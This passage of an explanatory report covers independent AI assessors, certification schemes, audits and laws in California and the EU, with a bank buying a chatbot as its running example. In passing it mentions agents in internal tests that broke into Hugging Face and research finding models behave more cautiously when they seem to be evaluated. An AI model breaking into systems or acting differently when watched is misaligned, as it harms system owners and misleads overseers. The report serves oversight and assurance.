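Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the agreements while saying that they don't meet the September promise. The assessors can examine things that an outsider could not have seen a year earlier, and OpenAI chose organisations with a record of publishing awkward findings. But unlike an ordinary employee, the assessors need the company's approval before talking to people in different teams.

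### Who pays, chooses, publishes and refuses

Doubts about the assessors had grown during the autumn. Huo (2026) reported questions about their science and independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive* lists a 22 October article by Evelyn Aswad, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations: Some Inconvenient Questions*. A rough test of independence is to ask who pays the assessor, who chooses it, who can publish and who can be refused.

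Payment arrangements vary. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. When a fee doesn't depend on the result, an assessor can't earn more from that contract by reporting a favorable one, but may still want to please the developer to win the next contract. Assessors that refuse fees have to find money elsewhere. At the end of 2024, Apollo was still looking for long-term donors, and its leaders spent much of their time fundraising.

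Goodfire has the most complicated position. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than a public report would, but the bank shouldn't count it as an outside check.

OpenAI chose all four assessors, and individual Transluce staff need its approval. It is reasonable for the company to check visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest, since someone could steal its model weights. The arrangement would be more independent if someone else drew up the list of qualified assessors and the company could object to a person only for stated reasons.

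The right to publish probably matters most, because readers can misjudge the whole field if developers block unfavourable reports. Suppose assessors write ten reports, four of them unfavourable, and developers block three of those four. The public then sees seven reports, one of them unfavourable, so the apparent share of unfavourable reports falls from 40% to 14%. There's no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and METR says its own conclusions were published unchanged, but readers shouldn't have to rely on developers choosing not to block reports.

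Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. OpenAI argues that confidentiality agreements allow it to share information it would otherwise withhold, and that deeper access needs strict security. METR agrees that a company may reasonably check a report for trade secrets. A model without safeguards could also do serious harm if it leaked. These reasons justify withholding a technical detail or a dangerous output, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the conclusion that a safeguard failed.

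The contracts therefore need a way to separate the two. Transluce's arrangement does this fairly well for released models, because the committee sees everything and readers learn whether redactions affected the conclusions. It does less for internal models, because if Transluce finds a serious problem in a model that OpenAI hasn't released, the committee will hear about it but the public may not. This gap is significant because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests.

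Developers can refuse access or information to every assessor described here, including the government institutes, which depend on their cooperation. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property under the terms of their arrangement, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. METR had proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was smaller.

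A published list of the assessor's requests that the developer refused would help the bank more than a general assurance of independence. If the developer had refused to let the assessor test the final safeguards, the bank would know to spend more of its own 240 hours testing them.

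## Certification, audits and legal requirements

Few buyers read an assessor's full report. Suppose the bank decides to buy a finished chatbot instead of building its own, and asks a vendor whether the product is safe. The vendor sends a short document, which might be a red-team report, an audit opinion, a certificate for the vendor's management system, or proof of the testers' accreditation. These documents support different conclusions, and a hurried buyer can easily conclude more than the document supports.

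### Four documents a vendor might send

| Document | What the bank can learn | What the bank still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | How certain testers made one version of the chatbot fail, for example by inventing a fee waiver | Whether the vendor fixed the flaw, and what other testers would have found |
| Audit opinion | Whether the vendor met stated criteria, such as testing each new version before release | Whether the criteria were strict enough, and whether the chatbot quotes the right fees |
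| Management-system certificate | That an outside body found suitable policies, roles and procedures at the vendor | How this particular chatbot behaves |
| Accreditation of the tester | That another body judged the testing firm competent for a type of work | Whether the firm tested this chatbot well, or at all |

A vendor could honestly provide a red-team report, an audit report, a certificate and an accreditation, and still sell a chatbot that misquotes the fee for every joint account. The red team may never have asked about joint accounts, and the auditor may have checked only that the vendor ran its tests. A body can issue the certificate or the accreditation without using the chatbot.

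The titles of these documents aren't always reliable either. Schellman, an audit firm, advises buyers to question a "red team" exercise that lasted a week or less, or where the IT department let the testers' deceptive emails past its normal controls. The advice is about network tests, but the bank could similarly ask how long a chatbot's testers had and whether the guard model was on.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, recommends a security audit for organisations that want to know whether their systems and policies meet a standard. It recommends a red team for those that have a custom or critical system and face capable or adaptive adversaries. By that guidance, the bank needs both an audit of the vendor's release procedure and a red team to imitate the patient fraudster.

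Security specialists have long warned that red teaming "is not an audit", because people disclose less when they are being graded. An engineer who suspects that the login check fails for customers with two accounts might mention it to testers who have come to help, but if she expects their findings to count against her team, she may wait to see whether they notice it.

Keeping red teaming completely separate from auditing could let a vendor hide serious findings from its auditor. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to give the auditor a list of the serious failures and the dates they were fixed, and for the auditor to judge the vendor on how it responded rather than on how many failures the red team found.

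### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. An auditor might ask the chatbot vendor who approves a new model version, how the company assesses risks, and what happens after a complaint. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 covers this management system, not the behaviour of AI agents.

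A certificate lasts three years. According to StartISO's *Module 5*, a training course, the certifier does a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, with a full recertification before the certificate expires. A chatbot's model may change several times between audits. That matters less than it would for a product certificate, because the auditor checks whether the vendor has a sound way of handling changes.

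Certification bodies carry out the audits, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, applies to them. A summary by iTeh, which sells the standard, lists rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' knowledge of AI. The organisation seeking the certificate pays for the audit. BSI, a large British certification body, publishes a fee schedule for AI conformity assessments, and the factors it lists include the number of controls and third-party agreements within scope.

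### Certifying an AI agent

AIUC-1 is a newer scheme for individual AI agents, and the bank's chatbot would probably qualify because it can look up balances and open disputes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the scheme in 2025. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the scheme and includes its requirements as an attachment. AIUC submitted the document in July 2026 in response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

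Under the July 2026 requirements, a company must have its agent attacked at least every three months, for example through structured red teaming, jailbreak attempts and prompt injection. Outside experts must also test it every three months for harmful replies, replies outside its intended scope, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. Another quarterly test covers other serious risks the company has identified. Together, these tests would cover the bank's greatest concerns: access to another customer's account, false promises and investment advice.

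The requirements specify how often to test but set no minimum number of attempts or maximum failure rate. A buyer still has to ask for both figures, because 20 good replies are compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

Some safeguards are also optional. In AIUC's example, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would have to show which tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and what records it keeps, and an outside tester would try to make it exceed its authority. But human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control. If the bank wants a member of staff to approve every refund, it can't assume that a certified chatbot works that way.

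AIUC accredits external auditors to check the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. The auditors include Schellman and BSI, which describes its part in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as an audit of operational controls. The scheme runs on an annual cycle, with technical retests each quarter.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the company's controls, then help close them, and then run the tests. The independent auditor makes its assessment only after these steps. This order helps companies pass, but it also means AIUC tests systems it has helped to improve.

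Zeltser is more worried about AIUC's commercial position. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that vendors qualify for by being certified. The vendor chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire, and auditors compete for repeat business. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

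AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This is a good argument if AIUC bears the losses, which a buyer could check by asking what share of a claim AIUC would pay itself.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest, distinguishes certification from assurance about a particular deployment. Certification shows that something meets specified criteria, while assurance shows that the controls suit that use and work in practice. For example, a vendor may have certified its standard chatbot with no access to any bank's accounts. Once a bank connects the chatbot to its database and adds its own instructions, the system is different, and the certificate provides only background information about it.

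For the same reason, Zeltser advises buyers like the bank to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

### Accrediting the testers

Accreditation is the assessment of those who carry out audits and certification. For ISO/IEC 42001, accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies, while for AIUC-1, AIUC itself accredits the auditors. These auditors gather evidence about controls and procedures, which takes different skills from attacking a chatbot. Accreditation for AI red teamers is much less developed.

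It is difficult to decide what such an accreditation should cover. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match each role on the development team, and can't audit any role it lacks. A firm with excellent network testers may have nobody who can judge advice to a customer in debt. A useful accreditation would therefore specify the kind of testing it covers.

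An accrediting body could use the planted flaws described earlier to test candidates. It would have to change the flaws regularly, because teams would learn what to look for.

### Lessons from older security schemes

Three well-known schemes in computer security resemble the options for AI. SOC 2 is a standard audit for companies that handle other companies' data. PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's security standard. CBEST is the Bank of England's programme of simulated attacks on financial firms.

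| Scheme | What outsiders examine | Who chooses the assessor | What the firm ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's general security controls | The company | An auditor's opinion |
| PCI DSS | Protection of card data, with a penetration test at least once a year | The company, from an approved list, though many small merchants assess themselves | A statement of compliance |
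| CBEST | Whether a realistic attack can get into the firm's live systems | The firm, from accredited providers, with the regulator overseeing the test | Findings and a repair plan that the regulator sees |

SOC 2 is the closest comparison for AIUC-1, which is marketed as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". It is also a cautionary example. According to Zeltser, auditors' promises of a "fast and easy" process have threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

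CBEST is the nearest precedent for red teaming a bank's AI. It begins with research into who would attack the firm and how, and specialists then imitate those attackers. The regulator learns the results, so the firm can't quietly ignore them. CBEST also separates the accreditation of testers from the judgement of any one firm. An AI version might have testers attack the bank's chatbot as well as its network.

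It is difficult to tell whether SOC 2, PCI DSS or CBEST has reduced breaches. If companies with a SOC 2 report were breached half as often as those without one, the audit might have halved the risk, or careful companies might be more likely to get audited. Nearly every business that takes card payments has to follow PCI DSS, which leaves few others for comparison. CBEST covers too few firms, with too few serious breaches, for a reliable count.

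A certificate doesn't guarantee security. The American retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards. The standard may still have prevented breaches at other retailers, but one case can't show how many. Older schemes like PCI DSS are therefore a better guide to how AI certification could be organised than to how much harm it would prevent.

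### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary way for assessors to gain official recognition, and AB 1405 requires people who sell certain audits to register.

Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. But the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

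The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. A developer may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend or remove an organisation, for example because of misleading reports. Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods and funding. The law doesn't require it to publish its findings on any particular model, so the public may learn much more about the organisation than about the models it assesses.

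Payment rules won't make assessors fully independent of developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR spent them on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A smaller organisation could hardly have afforded this work without the developer's help.

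No company has to hire one of these organisations before it builds or sells an AI system in California, but doing so brings a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a customer relied on a fee waiver that the bank's AI system had invented and then sued, the bank could cite the audit, but the court could still find the bank at fault.

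Earlier drafts went further. An Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis describes a version with a new commission and two standards, one for systems that met the law and a higher one for systems that substantially exceeded it. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary of an older draft, suggests that certification might have protected developers from liability. The enacted version seems wiser because, with no settled way to audit an AI system, strong legal protection would have rewarded companies for choosing the most lenient assessor.

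AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state. An audit a vendor buys only to reassure customers may fall outside the law.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the duties of registered auditors. Their reports must include the scope, the results, the evidence and suitable remedies for each deficiency. They must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access. The bank could use that list to focus its own testing on whatever the auditor had missed. But the law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, so the bank would have to ask the vendor for a copy.

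To stay independent, auditors also can't audit controls they materially designed or put in place, or assign anyone who held a responsible position on the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months. If these rules applied to the technical tests in AIUC-1, AIUC would have to show that its help in closing gaps didn't amount to designing the controls.

An earlier draft of the law banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version only bans them from seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired afterward therefore has some reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting.

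Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the law had come too early. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits with financial audits, without which he thought business couldn't work. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that AI auditing had no objective standards, so a registry would encourage audits of questionable quality. The enacted law allows for the possibility that standards may be lacking, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

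### Duties elsewhere

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models and to conduct and document adversarial testing. They can use their own staff for this. The duty falls on the model's developer, so a bank that builds a chatbot on a rented model doesn't take it on.

A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators as well, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a qualified evaluator. They can then use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Act also provides for an outside body to examine the technical documentation, datasets and models of some high-risk systems, though probably not a customer-service chatbot. BSI's fee schedule includes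 a section on these examinations.

| Measure | Does it require testing? | Does it require outsiders? | What legal benefit does it offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | No | No | An audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
| California's AB 1405 | No, it regulates those who sell certain audits | Only registered auditors may do those audits from 2029 | None for the audited company |
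| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | No | None, because compliance is compulsory |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for developers that sign | Usually | Signatories can use it to show compliance |

Other American measures rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use national and international standards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

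On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so its value depends on whom the companies appoint as auditors and what those auditors may publish.

### Speed, expertise and demand

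Supporters of voluntary certification can argue that it is available sooner than regulation. A company can complete AIUC-1 in about two months, while California's registration rule doesn't apply until 2029. A private scheme can also change quickly. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, whereas a law written in 2023 with detailed rules for chatbots would probably have covered little about agents that make payments.

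Private schemes can also draw on people who run these systems and know how they work and where they fail. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, argues that existing standards haven't kept up with AI agents, and lists Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the consortium's members. But several members also sell or use AI agents, so they may prefer requirements they can already meet.

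Customer demand may influence vendors more than either argument. Schellman reports that large buyers increasingly ask vendors about AI governance, and Zeltser thinks such requests are the clearest reason to get certified. A bank that refuses to buy an untested chatbot can change a vendor's behaviour without any new law. It could do the same by asking for test results directly, although a small bank might lack the staff to judge them.

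### Lenient assessors, old certificates and unsettled criteria

The most obvious objection is that vendors will look for a lenient assessor. Suppose each of three assessors has a 20% chance of passing a chatbot that should fail, and their decisions are independent. A vendor that tries all three has about a 49% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8³). The chance may be higher in practice, because vendors talk to one another and soon learn which assessor is most lenient.

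AIUC-1's defenders could answer that AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a vendor won't get an easier test by changing auditors. This is an advantage over schemes in which the chosen auditor does everything. But every certificate then depends on one company's methods, and AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". Another remedy would be to require vendors to disclose every assessor they hired for the same product, including those whose reports they didn't use.

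Certificates also go out of date. AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess a system after a material change, such as a new model version, new instructions, new data sources or new tools. If a developer updates its model at a random point between quarterly tests, the new version will run for about six and a half weeks on average, and up to 13, before the next test. AIUC-1 also requires internal testing before significant changes, which helps if the vendor knows about them. A bank can close much of this testing gap by writing a contract that requires notice of each model update, and by rerunning its own regression tests on the day of the update.

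A more basic problem is that, as Krywko reports, there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. He also describes research by Transluce in which models gave somewhat more cautious answers on the same tasks when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they raise the possibility that a chatbot will behave a little better for a certifier than for a customer. An assessor can reduce this risk by writing test messages that look like real customers' questions and sending them through ordinary accounts.

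Supporters reply that standards develop through use. Zeltser, who has followed security certifications for years, expects AIUC-1 to settle over several cycles, as vendors learn and buyers ask better questions. That seems likely, and waiting for perfect criteria would leave buyers with only vendors' promises. Still, the early certificates will rest on the weakest criteria. The bank can reasonably accept one as evidence that somebody tested the chatbot, if it also sees the test results and keeps its own red team for the version connected to its customers' accounts.
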